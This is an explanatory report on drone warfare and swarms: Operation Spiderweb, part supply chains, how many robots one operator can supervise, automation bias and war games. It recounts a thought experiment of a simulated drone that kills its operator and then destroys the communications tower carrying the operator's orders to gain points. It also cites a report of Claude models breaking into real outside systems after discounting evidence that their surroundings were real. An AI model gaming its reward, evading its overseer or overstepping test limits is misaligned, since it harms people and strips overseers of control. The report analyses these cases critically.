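The most famous example is Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes the method. Over 18 months, agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries. Russian drivers, who apparently didn't know what they were carrying, parked the lorries near the bases.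 The SBU then opened the cabin roofs remotely and 117 drones flew out, too close to the bases for the air defences to react in time.

Each drone carried a small hobbyist computer, a webcam and a mobile modem, and its pilot steered it over Russia's phone network. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, kept the drone steady when the pilot's commands arrived late. The SBU says some drones lost their signal and finished the attack using AI.

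The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so all 117 cost at most $117,000. Ukraine said they had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft and done up to $7 billion of damage, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Independent estimates are much lower:

- Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compares satellite images with video of the attack, gives 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.
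- American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*.
- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 destroyed on satellite images and up to 23 hit on video.

Even by Janes' count, Ukraine spent less than $10,000 on drones for each aircraft it destroyed. Most of the aircraft were bombers that Russia no longer makes.

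Insurgents and criminals use cheap drones too. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, found that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025 (The Guardian, *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount*, 2026). Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 in 2025. The total for 2026 had already reached 418 by early October (Díaz, *Colombia es el país con más ataques con drones en América Latina*, 2026).

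Armed groups that could never have afforded an air force now use drones. In the Sahel, the jihadist group JNIM has used them in more than 100 cases in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that Islamic State's West African branch used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025.

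### Who makes the parts

Ukraine assembles nearly all its own drones, but many of the parts come from abroad. China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their components, according to *Drones*, Tollast's (2025) study for the London think tank RUSI. China also produces around 90% of the world's neodymium, a metal used in the magnets of drone motors. One expert told Tollast that magnets from elsewhere would cost ten times as much. Taiwanese firms can pay up to ten times the Chinese price for video transmission chips.

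Thermal cameras, which let drones see at night, are another bottleneck. Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, and Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million, according to UA.News' *China’s share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%*. The West has a strong position in some specialised parts. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* notes that a handful of Western plants make the gallium-nitride amplifiers and infrared detectors that many drones rely on.

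Ukraine has tried hard to buy less from China. China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 38% in the first half of 2025 and 28% in the first eight months of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since some parts from Poland and the Czech Republic may be Chinese. When the Snake Island Institute surveyed 30 Ukrainian manufacturers in 2025, 29 still imported from China. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who runs the drone maker TAF, estimates that replacing every Chinese part with a Western one could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by a similar amount.

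A richer buyer can also buy the supplier itself. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese factory that made 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the factory.

On 18 November 2026 China began requiring export licences for more drone parts. According to El Español's *China restringe la exportación de componentes para drones* (2026), the rules cover drone autopilots and electric motors of at least three kilowatts, so they affect heavy drones more than small quadcopters. UNIAN's *Китай обмежує продаж деталей для "Шахедів"* reports that they also cover radio modules that can control more than ten drones, which a swarm's operator would want. Exporters must name the final user.

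Ukraine's industry has kept growing through several rounds of Chinese restrictions, which fall short of an embargo. Buchatskiy thinks it helps that Ukraine has many separate buyers, who find ways around the rules that one central purchasing office could not. But nobody knows how Ukraine would cope if China tried to cut it off completely. Small armed groups are less vulnerable because they can hide orders for a few hundred drones a year among consumer sales, which an army that needs millions can't do. Colombia's armed groups get most of their drones from China through ordinary commercial platforms, using front men and informal traders.

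### What large states can do with the same technology

Russia copied Ukraine's drones and then mass-produced them. President Putin said in April 2025 that the country had produced 1.5 million in the past year. Ukraine's prime minister estimated that Russia fired 530 jet-powered attack drones at Ukraine in August 2026 and had the capacity to launch up to 6,500 in November, according to the Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. These drones are faster than most of Ukraine's interceptors.

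Small workshops were important early in the war, but Buchatskiy calls the idea of a "garage shop" industry a myth. The leading Ukrainian makers have hundreds of employees, and their factories can cover hundreds of thousands of square feet, often underground. One produces 10,000 drones a month. The biggest took two or three years to reach this scale. A resistance movement would struggle to do the same while the police were looking for it.

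Communications can also favour the larger side. Early Ukrainian sea drones relied on Starlink, whose owner has refused a Ukrainian request for coverage. The Spiderweb pilots needed Russia to leave its phone network on. Drones guided by an optical fibre need neither network, but the fibre limits their range.

Computing is less of a barrier, at least for simple attacks. Tollast reports that only a small percentage of the drones in Ukraine can recognise targets automatically, because training the software is difficult. But once trained, the software costs almost nothing to copy and runs on a cheap board. The AI that might let a robot replace a policeman is much larger and still needs a data centre.

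A national security service carried out Spiderweb. It had agents in Russia, months to study the bases, and Soviet bombers in a museum at home, all of which were harder to get than the drones. Its planners reportedly used the museum bombers to train AI to find the aircraft's weak points.

ACLED's data give another reason to doubt that drones are shifting power to the weak. State forces were involved in 74% of the violent events it recorded in 2025, the highest share in its six years of global data. Their share of violence against civilians rose from 20% in 2020 to 35% in 2025, while hundreds of armed groups were acquiring drones. A few wars account for much of the increase, and it doesn't show that drones made governments stronger. But if drones were mainly helping rebels, one might have expected governments' share of violence to fall.

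Kingston (2025), a British writer on technology, expects autonomous weapons to give power to whoever owns them and their data systems, unless many people can make them. He wants Britain to set up public workshops and teach people about drones. Ukraine's experience suggests he is right about skills, since its software engineers learned to build weapons very quickly, but workshops can't make the neodymium magnets used in drone motors.

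### Defence against swarms

Defenders have to spot small drones, distinguish them from birds and friendly aircraft, decide which to stop first, and stop them, sometimes within a minute. Jamming is cheap but doesn't work on drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or can finish an attack without an operator. Missiles work, but a Patriot missile costs around $4 million, so armies are trying to stop drones with other drones.

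The American arms company Lockheed Martin (2026) described one such system in September after testing it at a US Army exercise. When radar detects a hostile swarm, software launches defensive drones from a lorry and calculates where they should go. They form a three-dimensional "wall" in the attackers' path and rearrange it as the attackers turn, speed up or split into groups. One operator manages the whole swarm and can order drones to lock onto and intercept individual attackers.

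The wall still worked when two drones temporarily lost contact. Lockheed showed that its drones could lock onto targets, but published no figures for how many they would bring down or at what cost. Both numbers matter a great deal:

cost per drone stopped = cost of one interceptor ÷ chance that it hits

Suppose an interceptor costs $2,500 and hits half the time. Each drone stopped then costs the defender $5,000. If the attacker's drones cost $1,000, the defender has to spend five times as much as the attacker. People often conclude that cheap drones favour the weak, but the result depends on how much money each side has:

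| Attacker's budget | Defender's budget | Cost of stopping every drone | Can the defender afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, $1 million | Government, $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| Rival state, $500 million | Government, $1 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
| Government, $1 billion | Militia, $1 million | $5 billion | No |

Expensive interception helps whoever attacks, including governments. A militia whose drones couldn't bankrupt the government would be helpless if the government used the same kind of drones against it.

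The militia's main advantage is that it can choose where to strike. A base needs about 200 of these interceptors, at a cost of $500,000, to stop 100 drones. If the government has 40 bases and can't move interceptors between them in time, it needs 8,000, at a cost of $20 million, to guard against an attack that costs $100,000. It can keep the ones it doesn't fire, and a rich state could easily afford them, but a poor one might protect the capital and leave its provincial police stations exposed. Researchers quoted by ADF Magazine urge governments in the Sahel to buy anti-drone systems, but admit that they are costly.

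Cheaper interception would help small countries survive an attack by a large neighbour. It would also help a dictator protect his palace, including from any part of his own air force that turned against him.

### Striking is not governing

Mexican cartels mostly use drones against people who live in the territory they are fighting over, whereas Colombian groups mainly target the security forces, according to Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026). Colombian groups' drone attacks killed 21 people and wounded 145 in the first five months of 2026, and a third of these casualties were civilians, according to B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026). Some of the drones struck homes and schools. These groups have gained power at the state's expense, but this has not given more freedom to the villagers living under the drones.

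A group that can destroy bombers or kill a minister with drones still can't use them to police a city. It needs people to collect taxes, settle disputes and arrest burglars, just as a government does. The Somali group al-Shabaab relied on people to rule the town of Xarardheere, which it controlled for 15 years, according to ADF Magazine. It lost the town in 2023, before receiving a large shipment of weapons, including drones, from Yemen's Houthis.

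A ruler might still hesitate to rob or imprison his citizens if he knew that thousands of them could attack him with drones. But an honest judge or a reforming president would face the same threat. Assassinations also give governments a reason to demand emergency powers and more surveillance, and frightened citizens may well agree. Wide access to drones could easily produce more disorder without protecting anyone's liberty.

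### What to measure

Whether robots spread power or concentrate it depends on a few measurable factors. The cost ratio in the table is the cost of stopping a drone divided by the cost of the drone. In the example above, the ratio was 5.

| Measure | Power spreads if it is | Power concentrates if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' drone budget × cost ratio ÷ ruler's budget for air defence | Above 1 | Well below 1 |
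| How long opponents could keep making drones if their main foreign supplier stopped selling | Years | Weeks |
| Share of opponents' drone missions that would succeed with satellite and phone networks off | High | Low |
| Share of police and guard posts that robots could fill | Low | High |

Governments currently do better than most armed groups on the first measure, though Ukraine shows that a medium-sized state with foreign money can hold out against a much larger one. The second measure is worrying even for Ukraine. The third is improving for the weaker side as more drones can find their own targets.

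The last measure probably matters most. As long as robots can do so little police work, a ruler still needs thousands of people to control a city, and opponents with drones can make those people's jobs very dangerous. Each side might then be able to stop the other from governing, which is roughly the situation in the most contested parts of Colombia and Mexico. If robots become good at police work while a few states and companies still control the supply of parts, the ruler will gain far more from robots than his opponents will.

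## Can one person supervise a swarm and stop it in time?

Robots reduce the number of people a ruler needs only if each operator can control many of them. One person has directed more than 100 robots in a trial, but the numbers reported from combat range from three to eight. These figures show how many robots a person can send somewhere. Judging whether each robot is about to attack the right target takes much longer, and the operator may finish too late to stop the attack.

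### How many robots one person has directed

The largest numbers of robots per operator come from OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to have one person steer 250 drones or ground robots through a mock city, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator on a team led by Raytheon commanded 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. DroneDJ's *New Raytheon tech lets a single operator control 130 drones* (2022) describes a virtual-reality display in which the operator could look behind buildings, test an assignment, and then order it by voice.

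Adams, Hamell and Walker (2025) analysed the workload of a commander whose robots explored a training village and looked for printed tags that stood for clues and enemies. Their paper, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concluded that the answer was yes. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. The news site circuit.press headlined the result "One Operator Can Manage 100+ Robot Swarm". That is fair if "manage" means giving the swarm jobs, but the commander did not have to approve 100 separate decisions to kill.

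In war the numbers are much smaller. One Ukrainian officer, whose unit has used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, usually sends three drones and says other units have sent as many as eight, according to To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*. The operator marks a zone to search and orders the drones to engage when they find an enemy position, and the software does everything else.

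Such a mission uses three drones and three people: a planner, an operator and a navigator. Without the software, it would take nine people. The operator handles all three drones, but the mission still needs one person per drone, not counting anyone who charges batteries or loads bombs.

Pasika leaves more to the operator, since its drones circle until they are given targets. Hambling (2025) explains in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* that the operator finds the targets by switching between the drones' cameras. Pasika's makers claim it makes operators three to five times as efficient, and insist it is not an autonomous swarm. A Ukrainian operator quoted by The Straits Times found it very effective against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for drones flown one at a time. The makers hope one person will eventually manage dozens of drones, but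 for now users fly small groups.

Other reports from the war give similar numbers. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bombers, assigns five of them to one pilot, according to Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*. A Russian developer also claims five drones per operator, in www1.ru's *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator* (2026), and says they fly at the same time rather than waiting while the operator switches between them. The same console's software can connect up to 240 machines, but that doesn't show how many one person can control. The Institute for the Study of War relays a different Russian claim, in which the operator switches between drones and the rest cruise until their turn.

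Even these small groups are unusual. Most cheap drones still have at least one operator each, according to a guest commentary for RUSI. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes coordinating three, eight or even 25 drones as a real technical achievement, but still far from coordinating hundreds across a large battlefield.

The British Army spent eight weeks in 2026 experimenting with a swarm of eight drones meant for tasks such as reconnaissance, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl's announcement doesn't give the number of operators, so we can't calculate the number of drones per operator. Defense Advancement's *British Army Conducts Swarming Drone Demonstration* reports that the Army's earlier demonstration, with four and six drones per operator, was the first time the military aviation regulator had issued that type of categorisation for a one-operator swarm. Sandia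 National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a system with a similar range, three to six ground and air vehicles per operator, that is meant to keep the operator in control at all times.

The Pentagon wants one person to command a mixed fleet. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit offered prizes worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for many kinds of vehicle (DIU (2026)). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that such vehicles typically needed at least one trained operator directing them constantly in all but the simplest tasks. With the orchestrator, a soldier with no special training could in theory direct a group of them.

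On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced and promised results when the contest ends. The announcement, relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), gives no number of vehicles per operator. The evaluators have run live tests and assessed whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

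Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at the launch, said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to attack at "increased speed and tempo". Doing both will be hard because people need time to understand what a system is doing.

### Fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) give a simple formula for the number of robots one person can handle in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*:

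fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If a robot can work alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 10 + 1 = 11. After helping the first robot, the operator has five minutes before it needs help again, which is enough time to help ten others.

The answer depends heavily on the job, as these invented but plausible figures show:

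| Job | Time alone | Attention needed | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a locked warehouse | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 61 |
| Carrying supplies on a known road | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 11 |
| Watching a crowd | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 3 |
| Flying a drone by hand | None | Constant | 1 |

The earlier garrison calculation assumed one operator for every ten robots. For that to work, each robot must operate alone for nine minutes for every minute of the operator's attention. This seems possible at a warehouse gate, but much less so at a demonstration.

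The number of robots one person can supervise can also fall within a day. Suppose the operator with 11 supply robots faces an ambush, and each robot can now be left for only one minute and needs two minutes of attention. The fan-out drops to 1.5, so most of the robots go unsupervised when supervision matters most.

The formula also assumes that robots need help only when the operator is free. If the 11 robots need it at random times, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of just over a minute for each 30 seconds of help, even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated such delays for drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* and found that including them cut the number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. The biggest delays came from operators not realising that a drone needed them.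 Even when the system was so automated that the operator only handled exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

A 67% cut would reduce the 11 robots to between three and four. That is close to what Ukrainian units report, although the match may be a coincidence.

Civil aviation faces the same problem. A NASA-sponsored working group tried to find the smallest number of people who could safely oversee a given number of aircraft. It found that no single ratio works, because the safe number also depends on nearby traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role, according to Aptima (2026), the company that runs the group. An operator may also have to hand aircraft over to a colleague during take-off, landing or a breakdown. Too little work is a problem as well as too much, since people who have watched nothing happen for three hours tend to be less alert when something does.

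### Directing is not judging

A person can send 40 robots to search a district with one sentence. But suppose each robot then proposes a target every ten minutes:

40 robots ÷ 10 minutes = 4 proposals a minute

If a swarm proposes 240 targets an hour and each takes one minute to check properly, the operator can check only 60. The operator can let the other 180 lapse, approve them without looking, or spend 15 seconds on every proposal and check none of them properly. An army that is losing ground will not want to let 180 possible targets go.

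Four people checking nonstop could barely keep up, and in practice it would take five or six, because proposals would come in bursts and people need breaks. That is far fewer than 40 pilots, but several times more than the "one operator" in the brochure.

If 12 of the robots have found the same column of tanks, the operator can check all 12 proposals at once. The operator can also reduce the number of proposals by asking for only certain kinds of target. Both methods work best against an army with recognisable vehicles in open country. They don't help much when the robots are proposing individual people in a town, where a minute may be far too short to check even one of them.

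The slowness of human judgement limits only those who care whether the targets are right, and it protects people only if someone can punish the operator for skipping that judgement. A ruler who wants a square cleared by evening, and who will never have to explain himself to a court, can approve all 240 proposals at once. He is limited only by how many robots one person can direct, which is the larger number and is growing faster.

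### When people trust the machine too much

A minute of checking also helps less if the person tends to agree with whatever the screen shows. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet on its way home, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

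Britain's board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's link to its headquarters wasn't working, so the crew couldn't consult the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The US Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

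Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American navy pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and their commander told them to bring the launchers to "ready". Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The humans were on the loop but didn't know that their command would make the system fire.

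The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots defended. The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitating is more dangerous than firing by mistake. In Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a rare mistake by the computer was likely to lead the crew to target a friendly aircraft.

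People should not always overrule machines. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the computer might have saved the airliner.

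Experiments show that people can trust AI too little or too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI, and they could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Giving military operators a short course on AI could therefore increase their over-reliance on it.

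In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to decide whether to fire at targets they had glimpsed among others. Wrong decisions had no real consequences, so the researchers tried to make the stakes feel more real by first showing participants pictures of civilians killed in drone strikes. A robot or an on-screen AI sometimes disagreed with a participant's decision. Its advice was random, but participants changed their minds in 58% of those cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

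Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in AI. Every doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while those given sound advice scored 85%. All the doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, were using skills they had practised for years, and weren't under fire.

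Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill needed to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But operators who are supposed to take over when a swarm fails will also find it hard to stay in practice. Jungherr and colleagues note that people who only monitor a system can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in.

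The best-known wartime allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped select people in Gaza as targets. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army let officers act on its recommendations after a sample suggested it was right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If 10% of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, a 20-second check would be too short to identify those 3,700 people.

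The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. The officers were anonymous and described what they had seen in their own units. The army described its required procedures, which a tired analyst checking the fortieth name of the day may not have followed. It has published no figures on how long analysts took. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026), a fiercely critical article, argues that such systems let a state present civilian deaths as computing errors and spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it. That danger exists even if the army's account is accurate,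 because a required check protects people only if someone measures whether analysts carry it out.

Lavender listed targets, and people flew the aircraft that dropped the bombs. In a swarm, the same 20-second check might be the last human involvement before the explosion.

### Why it is hard to stop a swarm

An operator who notices a mistake may not have time to stop it. A small drone flying at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second. If the operator needs ten seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, and the command takes two more to arrive and take effect, any drone that was within about 330 metres of its target when the problem began will already have hit it.

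A stop command may not arrive at all. The enemy can jam a radio link, and a fibre-optic cable can break, as an expert told Defense One about ground robots. Suppose each of 40 drones has a 95% chance of receiving the command. The chance that all of them receive it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average two drones carry on. Sending the command three times raises the chance of reaching all 40 to 99.5%, but only if the failures are independent. If a jammer blocks part of the battlefield, the drones there will miss all three.

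If a drone doesn't confirm a command to stop, the operator can't tell whether it has stopped but is unable to report it, or is still on its way to the target.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. It could land, fly home, circle until the link returns or continue the attack. A cautious design would let drones attack only while they receive a signal that permits it. An enemy could then disarm the whole swarm with a jammer, so an army has a strong reason to choose drones that continue attacking, even though nobody can stop them once contact is lost. Protesters seldom have jammers, so a ruler could use the cautious design against them without making the swarm less effective.

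Group behaviour creates problems that don't arise with a single drone. In the auction described earlier, the other robots took over a job when one robot stopped transmitting. In a swarm that works this way, an operator might see that drone B is about to attack an ambulance and order B to switch off. The other drones would stop receiving signals from B, treat its target as unassigned, and send drone C. The ambulance would still be in danger, even though each part of the software had worked as intended. To protect it, the operator would have to cancel the target instead of switching off the drone, and would have only a few seconds to realise this.

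Too much communication can also cause problems. Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, the Ukrainian officer told To Vima. A stop command sent over the same network would have to compete with that traffic, which is likely to be heaviest when a lot is happening.

Even a command that gets through can make things worse if it comes at the wrong moment. Walker and colleagues (2012) used the term "neglect benevolence" for one version of this, in which a swarm sometimes does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while. After an order to change direction, neighbouring robots need time to adjust to each other. If a second order comes when half of them have turned, the two halves start from different headings and may drift out of radio range. An operator who sees the swarm spreading out may send a third order to correct it, which could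 make the split permanent. Waiting would have been better, but the screen may not show whether the swarm is settling down or heading for a school.

Ukraine's Arms Monitor goes further in an article about Swarmer, arguing that a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm this "becomes impossible", so engineers have to prepare the software for lost links, navigation errors and faulty payloads. "Impossible" is about right for 40 drones in their final dive, but too strong for three drones circling a field while the operator chooses a target.

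### Limits set in advance

Commanders can control a swarm by setting limits before launch, much as a gunner, who can't recall a shell, controls it by choosing where and when to fire. They can confine the swarm to an area, make it stop after an hour, restrict it to a type of target such as tanks, and cap the number of attacks. Supervision then matters less, because the commander has already considered and accepted the worst that can happen.

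A rough calculation shows how much limits on area, time and warheads can reduce mistaken attacks. Suppose ten civilian cars per square kilometre pass through an area each hour, and the drones mistake 2% of them for military vehicles. In 2 square kilometres over one hour, 20 cars pass and the expected number of mistakes is 0.4. In 20 square kilometres over six hours, 1,200 cars pass and the expected number is 24. If the swarm carries only three warheads, it can act on at most three of these mistakes, however bad its software is.

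Such limits work best where there are few civilians and the target is easy to distinguish from everything else. For decades warships have carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, which stand out because very little else flies straight at a ship at that speed. But in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's gun hit an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it (both crew members ejected and survived). The friendly aircraft got into the danger zone even though the exercise was planned, so a bus could get into one in a city.

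The limits also have to suit the situation in which the weapon is used. The Patriot's preset criteria were part of the problem because they were too broad for that war. The situation can also change after the limits are set. An order to attack any vehicle on a certain road may be reasonable at noon and terrible at two o'clock, when refugees have started to use it. A commander can know roughly what will be on the road for the next ten minutes, but can only guess about the next week.

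How well a limit holds also depends on what enforces it. A drone with a 20-minute battery will be on the ground within half an hour whatever its software does. A boundary on a digital map is weaker, because the drone has to know where it is, and an enemy can mislead it with fake satellite signals. AI that interprets its own instructions adds another weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests in which they had been told everything was simulated. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so a rule such as "attack only inside the exercise" would have been little use.

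One person could responsibly launch more drones than he could watch if they had a small area, a short time, a distinctive target and a hard cap on numbers. If any of these limits were missing, he would be back to checking four proposals a minute. But the limits restrain only the machines, not the person who sets them, so they would not help the strike organisers in the earlier example.

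## What do war games and scenarios show about human control?

No two great powers have yet confronted each other with swarms, and no ruler has turned a robotic army on his own capital. Researchers therefore use war games, computer simulations and written scenarios to study whether human control would survive such a crisis. In a war game, people play the decision-makers and have to deal with the results of their choices. In a computer simulation, software makes the moves, so researchers can repeat it thousands of times. In a written scenario, the writers decide what everyone does.

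A war game or scenario can reveal how something could go wrong, or a decision that nobody had prepared for. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, the RAND war game designer Yuna Wong borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people, however clever, can't list the things that haven't occurred to them.

A war game can't show how likely a failure is. Suppose people play a game once and it ends in accidental war. The true rate of that outcome could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 100%, because even a 5% rate would produce it on the first try one time in twenty. Playing the game a hundred times would narrow the range, but only for that game, with those players and those rules. An article in War on the Rocks calls for games that researchers design like experiments and repeat often enough to produce statistics. Such games could show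 whether changing one rule changes what players do, but not the odds of a real war.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then took points away for this, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

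News sites around the world reported this as the result of an Air Force simulation. The Air Force denied having run one. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment". He still thought the outcome was plausible.

Some invented numbers show that the logic works. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60, and one that kills the operator first scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second score to 50, so obeying is better. But there is no penalty for destroying the tower that carries the operator's orders, so a drone that does this can attack all ten sites and score 100.

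AI systems do find ways to score points that their designers never intended. But whoever made up the story of the drone killing its operator also chose the scoring and gave the drone a weapon that could fire without approval. If the designers had locked the weapon until approval arrived, the drone would have gained nothing by killing the operator. The thought experiment shows that one way of rewarding a drone is dangerous. People who mistook it for a test result believed the much stronger claim that an actual AI had come up with this plan by itself.

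### Giving up control on purpose

Wong and her colleagues ran a game with human players to find out whether a crisis would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. RAND published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems.

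Before the game, its designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other without anybody caring. In the game, the fighting spread until it killed people, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". The machines' speed caused escalation that no player had intended or could manage.

The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal how determined they were. This makes sense in bargaining, because a threat is more believable if the person making it can no longer call it off. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. A government could therefore choose to disconnect a stop button that works perfectly. The evidence for this comes from one exploratory game, but engineers who work on stopping swarms in time should consider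 the possibility, since better engineering wouldn't prevent it.

Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution later ran a table-top exercise about accidents. In its scenario, a South China Sea crisis around 2030, an American carrier group supports the Philippines, and the United States and China both deploy large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. Existing rules for avoiding collisions fit these machines badly. Some, for example, require a lookout, which a boat with no crew can't have.

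The players concluded that America and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart argues that America would give up little, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway, and that at least one side's machines would behave predictably.

CNAS used another table-top exercise for *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), its study of drones in a war over Taiwan. CNAS wanted to find useful ways to fight with drones, so the exercise was unlikely to show people losing control of them. The study does show why an army might want to take people out of the loop. It recommends cheap one-way attack drones, with fairly simple autonomy, that could overwhelm a Chinese invasion fleet.

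The Maritime Executive's *Study* reports the reasoning for letting drones decide for themselves to attack. Even bases in the northern Philippines would be 400 miles from the fighting, and radio links would be unreliable. A drone flying at 200 km/h would take more than three hours to arrive, by which time a ship doing 28 km/h could have moved 90 km. A drone that can recognise a ship and decide to attack it doesn't have to be sent new coordinates.

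War games have produced different findings about how much drones would matter in a war over Taiwan. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that US Air Force games found networked, highly autonomous drones decisive. Garlauskas (2026) found in *Aquatic Tiger* that long-range robotic submarines were useful but not decisive, and vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. CNAS thinks drones alone would not win the war. These findings don't really contradict each other, because the games tested different machines under different assumptions. But if swarms repeatedly prove decisive in an air force's games, that air force has a reason to buy them quickly.

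### Experts who didn't ask how good the weapon was

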